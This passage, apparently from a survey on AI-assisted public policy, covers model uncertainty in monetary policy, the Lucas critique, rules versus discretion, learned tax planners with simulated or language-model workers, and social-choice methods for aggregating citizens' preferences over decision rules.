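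The test in 11 other models is stronger evidence, because the rules were not trained in them. It reversed the order of two linear rules from the neural-network economy. The one with the lower loss there did worse than Taylor's rule elsewhere, while the one that also used last quarter's figures did much better. The nonlinear rules, which had the best results of all, did not take part because these models could not accommodate them. (Both fitted economies also assume that people's behaviour stays the same when the bank's rule changes, an assumption that the economist Robert Lucas famously criticised.)

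*Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (Wang, Feinstein and Chen, 2025) fitted a linear model to data from 1955 to 2025 and compared learning methods of varying complexity. One of the simplest methods, which divides economic conditions into 1,512 cells and keeps a table of how well each action works in each cell, had the lowest average loss. Its loss was 615, compared with 681 for a neural network, 683 for Taylor's rule and 715 for never changing the interest rate.

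Wang and colleagues trained and tested every method in the same fitted model, so their comparison mainly shows which method is best at optimising that model. It does not show that simple methods are better for central banks. Losses also varied so much between simulated runs that the lead over the neural network is less than two standard errors, even with 200 runs each, and Wang and colleagues call the difference negligible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) finds that exact methods generally match or beat reinforcement learning on problems small enough for both, and stresses that reinforcement learning depends on accurate simulators.

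Newer work puts language models in charge of simulated economies. In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) connect a language model to six macroeconomic simulators and plan to test whether a model trained in some of them does well in others. They have not yet reported results for the trained model, only how the simulators score actions chosen by hand. In a simulated recession, a small interest-rate cut raised the loss from 216 to 219, and a cut ten times as large raised it to 248. Dubey and colleagues explain that a cut may take several quarters to help, so a score over a short period can penalise a sensible action. A language model trained on that score could learn to do nothing.

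More detailed simulators do not remove the problem. Even in simulators that represent individual households and firms, how these agents make decisions remains a central modelling choice, according to *Economic World Model* (2026).

A gain measured inside a fitted model proves that the rule is better, provided the model is right. The measured gain also tends to be too large, because optimisation favours rules that the model scores too highly. Suppose ten rules would do equally well in reality, and the model's score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. The rule with the highest score will look about 7.7 points better than it is, on average. Reinforcement learning searches far more than ten rules. An agency should therefore give more weight to gains in models not used in training, and more still to results from a small trial.

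### Acting less when the effect is uncertain

William Brainard's 1967 result, which explains why a cautious central bank can look as if it dislikes changing rates, is also the simplest remedy for an uncertain model. Suppose a government wants to raise employment by 10 units. Each unit of spending raises it by $b$ units, where $b$ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the government spends $x$ and wants the smallest expected squared miss, it minimises

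$$\mathbb{E}\left[(10 - bx)^2\right] = (10 - x)^2 + 0.25\,x^2.$$

The first term is the squared miss if the effect equals its average. The second comes from uncertainty about the effect and grows with the size of the action. The best choice is $x = 10/1.25 = 8$. Spending 10 hits the target on average but has an expected squared miss of 25. Spending 8 falls short by 2 on average but reduces the expected squared miss to 20.

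Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, apply the same idea to a whole path of interest rates. They compare a rule that treats the estimated effects of interest rates as exact with one that averages over the uncertainty in those estimates. In simulations based on American data, the averaging rule had the lower expected loss for at least 95 per cent of the plausible parameter values they tried. The typical regret of the rule that ignored uncertainty was almost eight times that of the averaging rule when the central bank surprised the public each quarter, and three times when it announced its path in advance.

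In the version with surprises, both rules recommended much higher interest rates for early 2006 than the actual ones, but the averaging rule's path was smoother and more moderate. These comparisons account for wrong numbers in the model but not for the wrong type of equations, because the simulations use the same type as the rules.

Brainard's argument for acting less under uncertainty applies to uncertainty about the effects of the government's own action. Uncertainty about how fast a problem will grow can make stronger action the cautious choice. For example, if cases in an outbreak are equally likely to double or to grow eightfold in a month, the expected growth is fivefold, but a ministry that used the midpoint of the two exponential growth rates would plan for only fourfold growth.

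A government also learns less from small actions. If other influences on employment have a standard deviation of 4 units, a government that spends 8 can estimate $b$ with a standard error of 0.5, while one that spends 4 gets a standard error of 1. Kitagawa and Martinalli point out that a policymaker who expects to decide again has a reason to experiment. A public body that does so imposes a larger action on today's citizens partly to benefit later ones.

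### Preparing for the worst model

Brainard's method needs a probability for each possible effect. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed an alternative for policymakers who distrust their model but can't say how likely the other models are. In one version, the policymaker considers every model whose KL divergence from the estimated one is at most $\eta$, and picks the action with the best worst-case result:

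$$\max_a\ \min_{p\,:\,D(p\,\|\,\hat p)\,\le\,\eta}\ \mathbb{E}_p\left[U(a)\right].$$

Here $U(a)$ is the value of the outcome after action $a$. Suppose a ministry can buy a new vaccine, worth 10 if it works and 0 if it fails, or a proven one, worth 7 for certain. According to the ministry's model, the new vaccine has a 10 per cent chance of failing.

| Divergence allowed ($\eta$) | Highest failure probability considered | Worst-case value of the new vaccine |
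|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9 |
| 0.044 | 20% | 8 |
| 0.154 | 30% | 7 |
| 0.311 | 40% | 6 |

If the ministry allows a divergence above 0.154, it buys the proven vaccine. If its model was right, it scores 2 points lower on average each time it makes such a choice. A ministry that allows a very large divergence will reject nearly everything new. Hansen and Sargent suggest considering only models that would be hard to distinguish from the estimated one using the available data, which at least ties the amount of caution to evidence.

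Worst-case control does not always lead to gentler action. In the employment example, suppose the government knows only that $b$ lies between 0.5 and 1.5. If it spends 8, it may miss the target by 6. If it spends 10, it can't miss by more than 5. So the worst-case choice is 10, which is too large by Brainard's method.

With repeated decisions, the calculation is much easier if the worst case can differ for each state and action, because a version of the Bellman equation still applies. But these worst cases can contradict each other. Suppose nobody knows how much a virus spreads in schools. The worst case for keeping schools open is that it spreads there a lot, and the worst case for closing them is that it spreads there very little, so closing them achieves little. A method that scores each action separately would score both actions too low, since only one of these cases can be true.

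*Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) compares actions under the same parameters. It points out that a worst-case objective can favour a rule that is far from the best under some model. Suppose the best possible score is 100 under one model and 10 under another. A rule that scores 40 and 10 has a better worst case than one that scores 95 and 9, but few officials would give up 55 points under the first model to gain one under the second. The paper's method limits the loss under each model separately, and with a limit of 10 per cent it would select the second rule. Somebody still has to list the models, and the method does not protect against a model missing from the list.

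### Out-of-date, late and distorted data

An agency can also reduce model error by learning from new data, but the world may change faster than the agency learns. Henderson and colleagues give the example of a pandemic, in which vaccination can quickly make one group safer while a new variant puts another at risk. Legal changes can also suddenly make a model out of date. If new rules change what importers must report about the nearly 15 million food shipments the US receives each year, a program trained on the old forms may lack some of its inputs.

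Discarding old data helps a program adapt to change but makes its estimates less precise. If about half of inspections find a violation, the estimated violation rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 recent inspections and 10 points with 25. Most methods also react only after a change appears in the data, although an agency often knows that one is coming. Henderson and colleagues suggest using such knowledge directly, for instance by allocating tests with a disease model that accounts for new variants and planned policy changes.

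Results can also arrive too late to guide the next decision. In Brazil, a federal agency's anti-corruption audits of local governments can take years, so it has to choose each year's audits before it knows what the last ones found. The early results may also be misleading. Suppose 30 of 100 audits will eventually find corruption, but those 30 take longer than the rest. If 60 of the clean audits and 10 of the corrupt ones have closed after a year, the corruption rate among closed audits is 14 per cent instead of 30. The program should treat the results of the 30 open audits as unknown and estimate how delay relates to the result, instead of learning only from closed cases.

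An agency's own choices also determine what it learns. Suppose factory A breaks pollution rules at 30 per cent of inspections and factory B at 50 per cent. An inspector visits each once and finds a violation at A but not at B, which has a 15 per cent chance. A program that always picks the factory with the higher recorded rate will then send every later inspection to A. A's recorded rate may fall, but it can never reach zero, and B's stays at zero because nobody goes back. Henderson and colleagues warn of such feedback loops in environmental inspections and cite research showing that predictive policing can have the same fault. Sending a few inspections to factories chosen at random breaks the loop, though some of those visits will look wasteful.

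Another distortion occurs when the records reflect earlier treatment. Henderson and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia that rated patients with asthma as *less* likely to die. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals had treated them quickly and thoroughly. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who could wait would have withdrawn the care that kept these patients alive. More records of the same kind would only have increased the model's confidence in its predictions.

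Interest rates pose the same difficulty. If a central bank raises rates whenever it expects inflation, and its action only partly works, the data will show high rates followed by high inflation. A program could wrongly infer that higher rates cause inflation, an error that may have contributed to the odd pattern in Hinterlang and Tänzer's neural-network economy. Economists therefore look for changes in interest rates that were not a response to the state of the economy. A central bank can hardly set rates at random to create such evidence, as a tax authority can by auditing randomly chosen returns.

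## People who respond to the decision rule

People find out how their government makes decisions and change their own plans in response, whereas a bridge decays at the same speed whatever maintenance plan the agency has adopted. A firm may delay an investment because it expects a tax break next year, and a taxpayer may not report some income because audits are rare. The transition model therefore depends partly on the decision rule that the government is using the model to choose.

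### The Lucas critique

Economists who advised governments in the 1970s usually worked with models of the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t),$$

where $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ is what the government does, $\varepsilon$ is chance, and $\theta$ is a list of numbers estimated from past data. To compare policies, they changed $x$ and kept $\theta$ fixed. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), objected that $\theta$ describes how people behaved under the old policy. Part of that behaviour came from what they expected the government to do, so $\theta$ will change when the policy does. The comparison can then fail even if the model was exactly right beforehand.

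One of his examples is consumer spending. In Milton Friedman's theory, people spend a fraction $k$ of what they regard as lasting income and largely ignore temporary gains and losses. An economist who measures how spending changes with income will find

$$k \times \frac{\text{variance of lasting income}}{\text{variance of lasting income} + \text{variance of temporary income}}.$$

Suppose $k$ is 0.9, and temporary income has had twice the variance of lasting income. The estimate is then 0.3. If the government introduces a permanent benefit of £10 a week, the model predicts £3 a week of extra spending, but people who believe the benefit will last spend £9. More data from before the benefit would make the estimate of 0.3 more precise without correcting this error.

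A good forecasting record does not answer the objection either. Lucas pointed out that forecasters kept refitting their equations, rarely used data from before 1947, and corrected each forecast by the size of recent errors. These habits help a model follow gradual changes in behaviour, which is what forecasting the next quarter requires, but they don't show how people would respond to a rule that nobody has tried.

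An early reply, *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models*, kept two existing models of the American economy but let people's expectations respond to the new rule. This requires a theory of how people form expectations, which can also be wrong. In *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, Chatelain and Ralf (2020) argue that Lucas turned a hard measurement problem into an impossible one. They report that several economists who looked for the shifts he predicted found little change in key equations between 1960 and about 1980. But they add that two underlying changes can cancel out and leave an equation looking stable. How much behaviour shifts has to be measured case by case.

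### When the best action each time is a bad plan

Kydland and Prescott (1977) argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that choosing the best action at every step can fail even when everyone agrees on the objective and the government's model is correct.

Kydland and Prescott's simplest example is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. Once houses are there, though, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. To add some numbers, suppose 100 families would each gain 1 by living on the plain, an unprotected flood would cost each of them 3, and a levee would cost taxpayers 200. If the houses exist, the government builds the levee because it costs less than the 300 in damage it prevents. The families foresee this and move in, so society gains 100 and pays 200. If the government could bind itself never to build a levee, the families would stay away and nobody would lose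 anything. Kydland and Prescott note that in practice a law against building on the plain can have the same effect.

The general argument needs only two periods. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the government's actions, $c_1$ and $c_2$ the citizens' choices, and $S(c_1,c_2,a_1,a_2)$ the agreed objective. When the second period arrives, $c_1$ is history, so the government chooses $a_2$ to satisfy

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial c_2}\frac{\partial c_2}{\partial a_2} = 0.$$

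A government that fixed $a_2$ in advance would add another term to the left-hand side:

$$\frac{\partial c_1}{\partial a_2}\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial c_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial c_2}\frac{\partial c_2}{\partial c_1}\right).$$

This term is the effect of the *expected* second action on the citizens' first choice. In the flood plain, it is the effect of the expected levee on the decision to build a house. The term vanishes only if expectations don't influence $c_1$, or if a change in $c_1$ doesn't affect the objective. The Bellman equation also omits it, because the equation takes the present state as given and optimizes only from there onward.

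Choosing afresh at each step is called *discretion*, and binding future choices to an announced rule is called *commitment*. Here the government would like to depart from its announced rule even though it has a single, constant objective. A council that combines residents with different discount factors also abandons its plans, but because of how it adds up their values. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, attributes the government's problem to two conditions together: people's current decisions depend on what they expect the government to do, and those decisions also affect other people.

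Tax audits meet both conditions. Suppose a false claim saves a taxpayer £300, and an auditor who finds it takes back the £300 and adds a fine of £2,700. Cheating loses money on average once the chance of an audit exceeds 10 per cent. But if the threat of an audit keeps everybody honest, each audit costs money and finds nothing. A program that maximises the tax found per audit would then move auditors elsewhere, and the cheating would start. The agency therefore has to commit in advance to some audits that will look pointless when it carries them out.

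### The inflation case

Kydland and Prescott applied the argument to inflation. In a version with numbers, a government wants to minimise

$$x^2 + (u-3)^2, \qquad u = 5 + x^e - x,$$

where $x$ is inflation, $u$ is unemployment and $x^e$ is the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages. Unemployment tends towards 5 per cent, the government would like 3, and only surprise inflation can push it below 5. For any given expectation, the best choice is $x = (2 + x^e)/2$.

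| Inflation people expect | Government's best choice | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 4.75 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

If people expect no inflation, the government can reduce its loss by surprising them with some. But people learn to expect 1 per cent, then 1.5, and so on up to 2 per cent, where their expectations are correct and the government has no reason to change course. Under discretion, unemployment returns to 5 per cent and the loss is 8. With a binding commitment to zero inflation, unemployment would also be 5 per cent, but the loss would be 4 because there would be no inflation.

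Retraining a system on fresh data can follow a similar path. Kydland and Prescott simulated a government that uses an investment tax credit to steady the economy. Economists estimate how firms invest, the government computes the best rule assuming firms will behave as before, firms adapt to the rule, and the economists estimate again. In one example the economy improved for two rounds and got worse after the third. It settled in a state clearly worse than if the government had never varied the credit, roughly equivalent to every variable being 10 per cent further from its target. In another example the swings grew larger every round. Chatelain and Ralf point out that this government repeats the same mistake about firms each time, so the simulation illustrates the Lucas critique more than the argument about commitment. The simulation is still a warning for any agency that plans to keep its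 system up to date by refitting and reoptimising, because the first two rounds in the first example would have looked like success.

### Ways to keep a promise

Concern for its reputation can give a government a reason to keep a promise of zero inflation even without a binding rule. Suppose people expect zero inflation as long as the government has always delivered it, but expect 2 per cent in every year after a breach. Breaking the promise cuts this year's loss from 4 to 2 but raises the loss in every later year from 4 to 8. Keeping it is therefore better for any discount factor above one third. A government that is sure to lose office next year does not have this reason to keep its promise.

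The public also has to be able to see whether the government kept its promise. Stokey discusses a central bank that can either fix its exchange rate, which everyone can observe, or control the growth of money, which people can only infer from inflation. If the bank can bind itself, it should pick whichever gives steadier inflation. If it depends on its reputation, it may do better with the exchange rate even when inflation is somewhat less steady, because when the bank controls money growth, bad luck will sometimes look like cheating and destroy the public's trust. A government that relies on a complicated decision rule, such as a neural network, has the same difficulty, because few people could tell a breach of the rule from its response to an unusual input.

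Kydland and Prescott recommended comparing whole rules by predicting how people would behave under each, then adopting one that works well. They wanted rules simple enough that any deviation would be obvious, and suggested that Congress could legislate them with a two-year delay before any change took effect. Patents already follow a standing rule. Letting everyone copy an invention would be efficient once it exists, but hardly anyone proposes deciding case by case whether to allow it. Stokey adds that a hard-to-change rule protects the public against incompetent or short-sighted governments, which she thinks cause many of the biggest blunders.

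A rigid rule is expensive when conditions change. Suppose chance also raises or lowers unemployment by the same number of points, with equal probability, and the government sees the shock after people have formed their expectations. The average losses are then:

| Decision rule | No shocks | Shocks of 2 points | Shocks of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero inflation always | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Discretion | 8 | 10 | 16 |
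| Commitment to inflation of half the shock | 4 | 6 | 12 |

When shocks are large, discretion is better than the rigid rule. A rule that states in advance how the government will respond to shocks is better than both, provided the public can check how large the shock was. If only the government can see this, it can use a false claim of a shock to excuse inflation.

Control theory can find such rules, although Kydland and Prescott claimed that no one could apply it to economic planning. Chatelain and Ralf describe how the engineers Marwan Simaan and Jose Cruz had already shown in 1973 that, in games where a leader moves first and a follower responds, the leader's best announced plan stops being the best one if the leader recalculates later. Guillermo Calvo observed in 1978 that this inconsistency disappears if the government optimises once and then keeps to the plan. Kydland and Prescott themselves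 published a method for computing committed plans in 1980. It in effect adds a record of past promises to the model's state, much as a fair allocation over time needs a record of who has received what. The main obstacle has always been stopping a later government from recalculating, rather than the mathematics.

Another solution is to change the objective. Suppose the central bank is told to aim for 5 per cent unemployment instead of 3 and can choose afresh every year. Its best choice is now $(x^e + \text{shock})/2$, people expect zero inflation on average, and the results match the last row of the table exactly. This bank does better on the public's objective than a bank that pursues that objective directly. Kenneth Rogoff made a related proposal in 1985, for a central banker who gives unemployment less weight than society does. So a proxy objective can be better than the true one when people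 respond to the objective itself. This solution still requires commitment, because somebody must prevent ministers from changing the target back to 3 per cent.

It is doubtful that this problem explains much real inflation. Chatelain and Ralf quote the economist Alan Blinder, who blamed the inflation of the 1970s on the Vietnam War, the end of fixed exchange rates and two oil shocks. Blinder also noted that soon after the theory appeared, Paul Volcker, as head of the US central bank, and Margaret Thatcher resisted the temptation it describes and brought inflation down, though the process was painful. The inflation example assumes a government that keeps aiming for unsustainably low unemployment, while the flood plain and audit examples need no such assumption.

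### A tax planner among learning workers

One way to include people's responses in a model is to simulate people who learn. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) uses a game in which workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade with each other and build houses for coins. Each game has either 4 or 10 workers and lasts for ten tax years of 100 steps each. Workers differ in skill, which determines how much they earn from a house. A planner can see their trades but not their skill. At the start of each year, it sets the tax rate for each of a fixed set of income brackets, and the workers share the revenue equally.

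Learning takes place at two levels. At the inner level, each worker learns to maximise its own discounted utility, which rises with its coins at a diminishing rate and falls with its labour. At the outer level, the planner learns tax rates that maximise social welfare. Both use neural networks, and each changes the other's problem as it learns. Workers who face high taxes before they have learned to earn may learn to do nothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore phased in labour costs and then taxes, and exposed the workers to random tax rates before the planner began to optimise.

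They tried two objectives for the planner. One is the average of workers' utilities, each divided by the worker's income before tax, so someone who earns 10 coins counts ten times as much as someone who earns 100. The other is equality times productivity, where productivity is the total number of coins and equality is 1 minus the Gini index, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This product is a generalised Gini welfare function. With four workers, one more coin adds 2 to the score if it goes to the poorest, 1.33 or 0.67 if it goes to the second or third poorest, and nothing if it goes to the richest. This score gives no weight to how hard anyone works.

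There were three comparisons: no taxes, a stylised version of the US federal income tax, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives tax rates from the distribution of income and from its *elasticity*, or how strongly income responds to taxes. In a simple economy where 100 workers each make a single choice and don't interact, the planner learned almost the same rates as the formula, which is correct there. In the grid game it did better:

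| Gain over the Saez formula | 4 workers | 10 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted utility | 8% | 2% |
| Equality times productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

These figures are for an open map. On four other maps the planner also had the highest average scores, though in one case its lead over the US schedule was not statistically significant. Saez's formula always came second on weighted utility, but the US schedule often beat it on equality times productivity.

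The formula did worse because it assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else. In the game, a higher rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins applied directly only to the most skilled worker. That worker then bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less. A standard regression on the simulated data gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. In the top-rate formula used earlier, with $a = 2$ and no weight on top earners, these elasticities give rates of 36 and 14 per cent respectively. The comparison was fair because Zheng and colleagues used the elasticity that worked best for the formula, not the regression estimate.

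High earners also learned to game the tax by concentrating their income in some years and earning little in others, which reduced their total bill. This worked because the planner's highest rates fell on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, with lower rates above that. Suppose a tax takes 50 per cent of the first 100 coins and 10 per cent of the rest. Someone who earns 100 in each of two years pays 100 in total, while someone who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the other pays 60. If the two rates are swapped, the steady earner pays 20 and the uneven earner 60. As expected, Zheng and colleagues saw no such gaming under the progressive US schedule. The planner scored higher overall despite the gaming, but a real tax authority might object to a system that rewards people who can choose when they are paid.

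Zheng and colleagues say that their framework does not suffer from the Lucas critique because the workers adapt to the taxes, but this is true only of the responses they built in. Workers in the game can shift income between years, but they can't hide it, emigrate or vote. Also, in training of this kind, each update to the planner takes the workers' current habits as given, including their guesses about later years. The planner can learn how workers react to rates they see, but not what a credible promise about future rates would achieve, so it may settle on the kind of plan that discretion produces.

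### Language models as taxpayers

Newer systems replace the learning workers with language models playing particular people. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives 100 copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the skills and personal histories of imaginary Americans, based on census data. Each decides how many hours to work. A planner, run on the same model, sets rates in up to seven tax brackets and can change each rate by as much as 20 percentage points a year. The workers and planner adjust without retraining, using past results that the program writes into the prompt, including the best tax schedules so far.

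The planner lets workers adapt to each tax schedule before changing the rates, so it compares schedules by their effects after adaptation, as Kydland and Prescott advised. It reached 90 per cent of the best welfare found with tax years of 128 steps and 62 per cent with years of 8 steps, but the runs with short years were also much shorter overall.

The objective is again utility divided by income before tax. In the main test, a worker who is dissatisfied with the tax system also loses a fixed amount of utility. The planner's schedule raised welfare by 93 per cent over the current US rates. The researchers then searched for improvements and found a schedule, which they label a Saez schedule, that raised it by 114 per cent. Saez's method also did better in a simpler test with three brackets. The paper's abstract reports improvements over Saez, but in its results section the planner comes close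 to Saez without beating it. Since the Saez schedules started from the planner's own solution, the results suggest that a language model found a good region and ordinary optimisation then found a better schedule within it.

The 93 per cent probably depends heavily on the penalty for dissatisfaction. One imaginary entrepreneur wants to keep at least 65 cents of the next dollar she earns, so she is satisfied at a tax rate of 32 per cent but not at 36 per cent. The penalty is so large that rates wrong by one bracket can halve a worker's utility. A planner can therefore gain a great deal by moving rates just below such thresholds, which come from a language model's portrayal of an entrepreneur.

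Karten and colleagues also let workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other and left the third about 25 per cent worse off. With 100 workers, the leader changed almost every year, and welfare jumped or sank with each new schedule.

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulates 50 households over 120 months. Each household is a language model that decides every month how much to work and spend, and reviews its experience every quarter. The simulation also models prices, wages, interest rates and unemployment. The planner, another language model, sees everyone's income and wealth along with recent figures for productivity and equality. On equality times productivity, it did about as well as the US tax schedule and Saez's formula for the first 40 months and better than both after that. Inflation was about 8 per cent, higher than under Saez's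 formula.

Under the prompt, the planner has total freedom over the rates and must aim for what it considers "best for society" rather than maximise that score, so the true objective depends on how the language model interprets those words. The score is also flawed because it measures "productivity" as households' average wealth in dollars, without correcting for inflation. At 8 per cent inflation, prices more than double in ten years. Inflation could account for some of the lead over Saez's formula, but it can't explain the whole ranking, because the economy without taxes had the highest inflation and the lowest score.

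*Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) trains a new planner in the AI Economist's grid game, again with four workers who keep learning. *PoliticalSim* (2026) describes a language-model planner by Chen and colleagues that adjusts inflation targets as well as taxes. Both projects are more ambitious than setting tax brackets, but they still depend on the assumption that the simulated public behaves like the real one.

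### How well simulated people stand in for real ones

Without taxes, workers in the AI Economist simulator are at their most productive, because they keep everything they earn, whereas households in the TaxAgent simulator are at their least productive, and more than 10 per cent of them are unemployed. The two simulators measure productivity differently, which may explain part of the contrast. Still, a minister who used them to find out whether a tax cut would encourage work could get opposite answers.

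Simulated workers trained by reinforcement learning show what people would do if they pursued a known goal skilfully. Zheng and colleagues argue that this approach suits taxation, where the stakes are high and people get repeated practice. It probably suits large firms and wealthy people with accountants better than a family filling in its own tax form. The review *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (2025) notes that the AI Economist leaves out human behavioural factors and relationships between people. In the preprint, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) say their results are not ready for use as real-world policy.

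Language models can imitate habits and opinions that are hard to write as a formula, but the evidence on their accuracy is mixed. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) reviews one study in which their survey answers correlated strongly with people's, and another in which their decisions differed from those of both real people and perfectly rational agents, and changed with the wording of the prompt. A tax planner needs to predict how people will change what they do, which is harder than matching their survey answers. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that groups of simulated people drift towards agreement when real people would still disagree. In its own experiments, letting simulated interest groups talk over several rounds did not improve forecasts of policy decisions. Stronger models than the small ones used in these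 tax experiments are now available, but a model that calculates its tax bill perfectly may behave less like an ordinary household.

For now, simulated people are more useful for finding loopholes than for measuring gains. The income-shifting trick follows from the arithmetic of the tax schedule, so anyone can check it by hand, and it would tempt real taxpayers even if nothing else in the game were realistic. A claim that a schedule raises welfare by 12 or 93 per cent depends on the simulator's estimate of how strongly people respond. Before relying on such a figure, an agency could test whether the simulator correctly predicts the effects of a past reform. If the simulator uses language models, the reform has to be more recent than their training data, because otherwise a correct prediction may only show that the result was in that data.

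## Choosing a decision rule when citizens disagree

If citizens want different results, a perfect forecast of how people will respond to each decision rule is not enough to choose one. More data about their preferences may not be enough either. Rawat simulates a population in which 60 per cent of people have one set of values and 40 per cent another, and fits a single reward function to everyone's comparisons of six options. Both groups rank one pair of options the same way. As the number of comparisons grows, the fitted function reverses that ranking more often, until it does so in every run. A method that follows the majority on each pair never reverses it.

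### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Counting majorities has a problem of its own. Suppose a council must choose a budget plan that puts roads, schools or clinics first, and three groups of equal size rank the plans like this:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Roads | Schools | Clinics |
| Parents | Schools | Clinics | Roads |
| Pensioners | Clinics | Roads | Schools |

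Two groups out of three prefer roads to schools, two prefer schools to clinics, and two prefer clinics to roads. This is a *majority cycle*, like the one among the voters with three different discount factors. If the council first votes between roads and schools and then puts the winner against clinics, clinics win. If it starts with schools against clinics, roads win. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result. A program can't maximise a score that represents the majority's view, because no score can rank roads above schools, schools above clinics and clinics above roads.

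In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. If there are at least three options and at least two voters, no method of turning the voters' rankings into a collective ranking meets all of these conditions:

- The method works for every possible combination of rankings.
- The collective ranking covers all the options and contains no cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
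- The collective order of two options depends only on how voters rank those two. This condition is called *independence*.
- There is no dictator, meaning a voter whose preferences always prevail.

Majority voting fails the second condition in the council's case. The theorem does not apply to welfare functions because they also compare welfare between people, which raises the problems of scale described earlier. Each method below gives up at least one condition or uses information beyond rankings.

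### Voting over every possible rule

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) adapts voting methods to choosing a decision rule when citizens share one Markov decision process but have different reward functions. There are far too many possible rules to rank one by one.

Alamdari and colleagues instead represent each rule by its *occupancy measure*, which records how much of the time the rule spends in each state taking each action. In the earlier bridge example, over the long run, three rules look like this:

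| Rule | Good, left alone | Poor, repaired | Poor, left alone | Average yearly reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair when poor | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 6.33 |
| Repair half the time when poor | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5.75 |
| Never repair | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.00 |

If $d(s,a)$ is the share of time a rule spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, its average reward for citizen $i$ is

$$J_i = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,R_i(s,a).$$

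Citizens with different rewards $R_i$ apply them to the same shares. The shares are also coordinates, so each rule is a point, and all the possible rules together fill a solid with flat faces. (Hall and colleagues use the same representation to maximise welfare functions with standard optimisation methods.)

Each citizen then ranks a rule by the share of the solid's volume made up of rules that are no better for that citizen. A rule with a share of 80 per cent has an 80 per cent chance of being at least as good for the citizen as a rule drawn at random from the solid. Doubling a citizen's rewards doesn't change these shares, so nobody gains influence by using bigger numbers.

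Alamdari and colleagues use the shares in four ways. The first is the *Borda count*, which in an ordinary vote on three options gives 2 points to a voter's first choice and 1 to the second. In the council's cycle, every plan gets the same number of points. Suppose instead that 60 residents rank roads first, schools second and clinics third, while 40 rank schools first, clinics second and roads third. Schools win with 140 points to 120 for roads and 40 for clinics. If the council withdraws the clinics plan, roads beat schools by 60 to 40, so the Borda count violates independence. To choose a decision rule, the method adds up volume shares instead of points and picks the rule with the highest total.

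Designers who fit a Bradley–Terry reward to people's comparisons may be using the Borda count without knowing it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that, with unlimited data, the standard fitting method ranks options in the same order as the Borda count.

In *approval* voting, a citizen approves of a rule if they prefer it to at least a set share of all rules, such as 90 per cent, and the rule with the most approvals wins. This method also gives up independence, because a rule's share depends on all the alternatives.

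The *proportional veto core* gives a group with 40 per cent of citizens the power to veto 40 per cent of the rules. More precisely, the group can block a rule if all its members prefer the same set of alternatives to it, and that set makes up more than 60 per cent of the volume. To find a rule that no group can block, the program has each of $n$ citizens in turn remove slightly less than $1/n$ of the original volume, starting with the rules that citizen likes least, and then picks from what is left. Some rule always survives, but the method only separates acceptable rules from unacceptable ones, so it does not produce the complete ranking that Arrow required.

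*Quantile fairness* measures the share of all rules that each citizen likes less than the chosen one, and makes the smallest of these shares as large as possible. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some rule always brings the smallest share to at least $1/e$, or about 37 per cent, however many citizens there are. Their proof treats the set of rules as a solid and picks the rule at its centre of gravity. The rules that a citizen likes less than this one all lie on one side of a flat cut through it, and by a theorem of Branko Grünbaum, each side of such a cut contains at least $1/e$ of the volume.

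The 37 per cent guarantee is much stronger than the one for the product of people's welfare, which shrinks to a millionth when there are a million citizens. But it concerns how a rule ranks among the possible rules, not how much welfare it produces. If most possible rules are terrible, a rule can beat 37 per cent of them and still be bad.

Volume also depends on how the designer describes the options. Suppose a council can either resurface a road or plant a park each year. One of its two residents wants only roads, and the other wants only parks. Quantile fairness gives each of them half the years. If the designer lists parks with oak trees and parks with lime trees as separate actions, roads get only 29 per cent of the years, even though neither resident cares about the type of tree. A randomly drawn rule now includes more parks, so the resident who wants roads needs fewer of them to do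 better than under half of all rules. Giving up independence can have this effect, and few people would notice it from a list of actions.

The methods also differ in how hard they are to compute. With good estimates of the volumes, a program can find a rule that is in the veto core, or one that is close to the best for quantile fairness, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Approval voting is easy if the threshold is at most $1/e$, since some rule then satisfies everybody. Above a threshold of 7/8 it is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. If citizens approve only of their favourite rules, even finding a rough approximation to the winner is NP-hard. Alamdari and colleagues suspect that the Borda count is hard too, but did not prove it.

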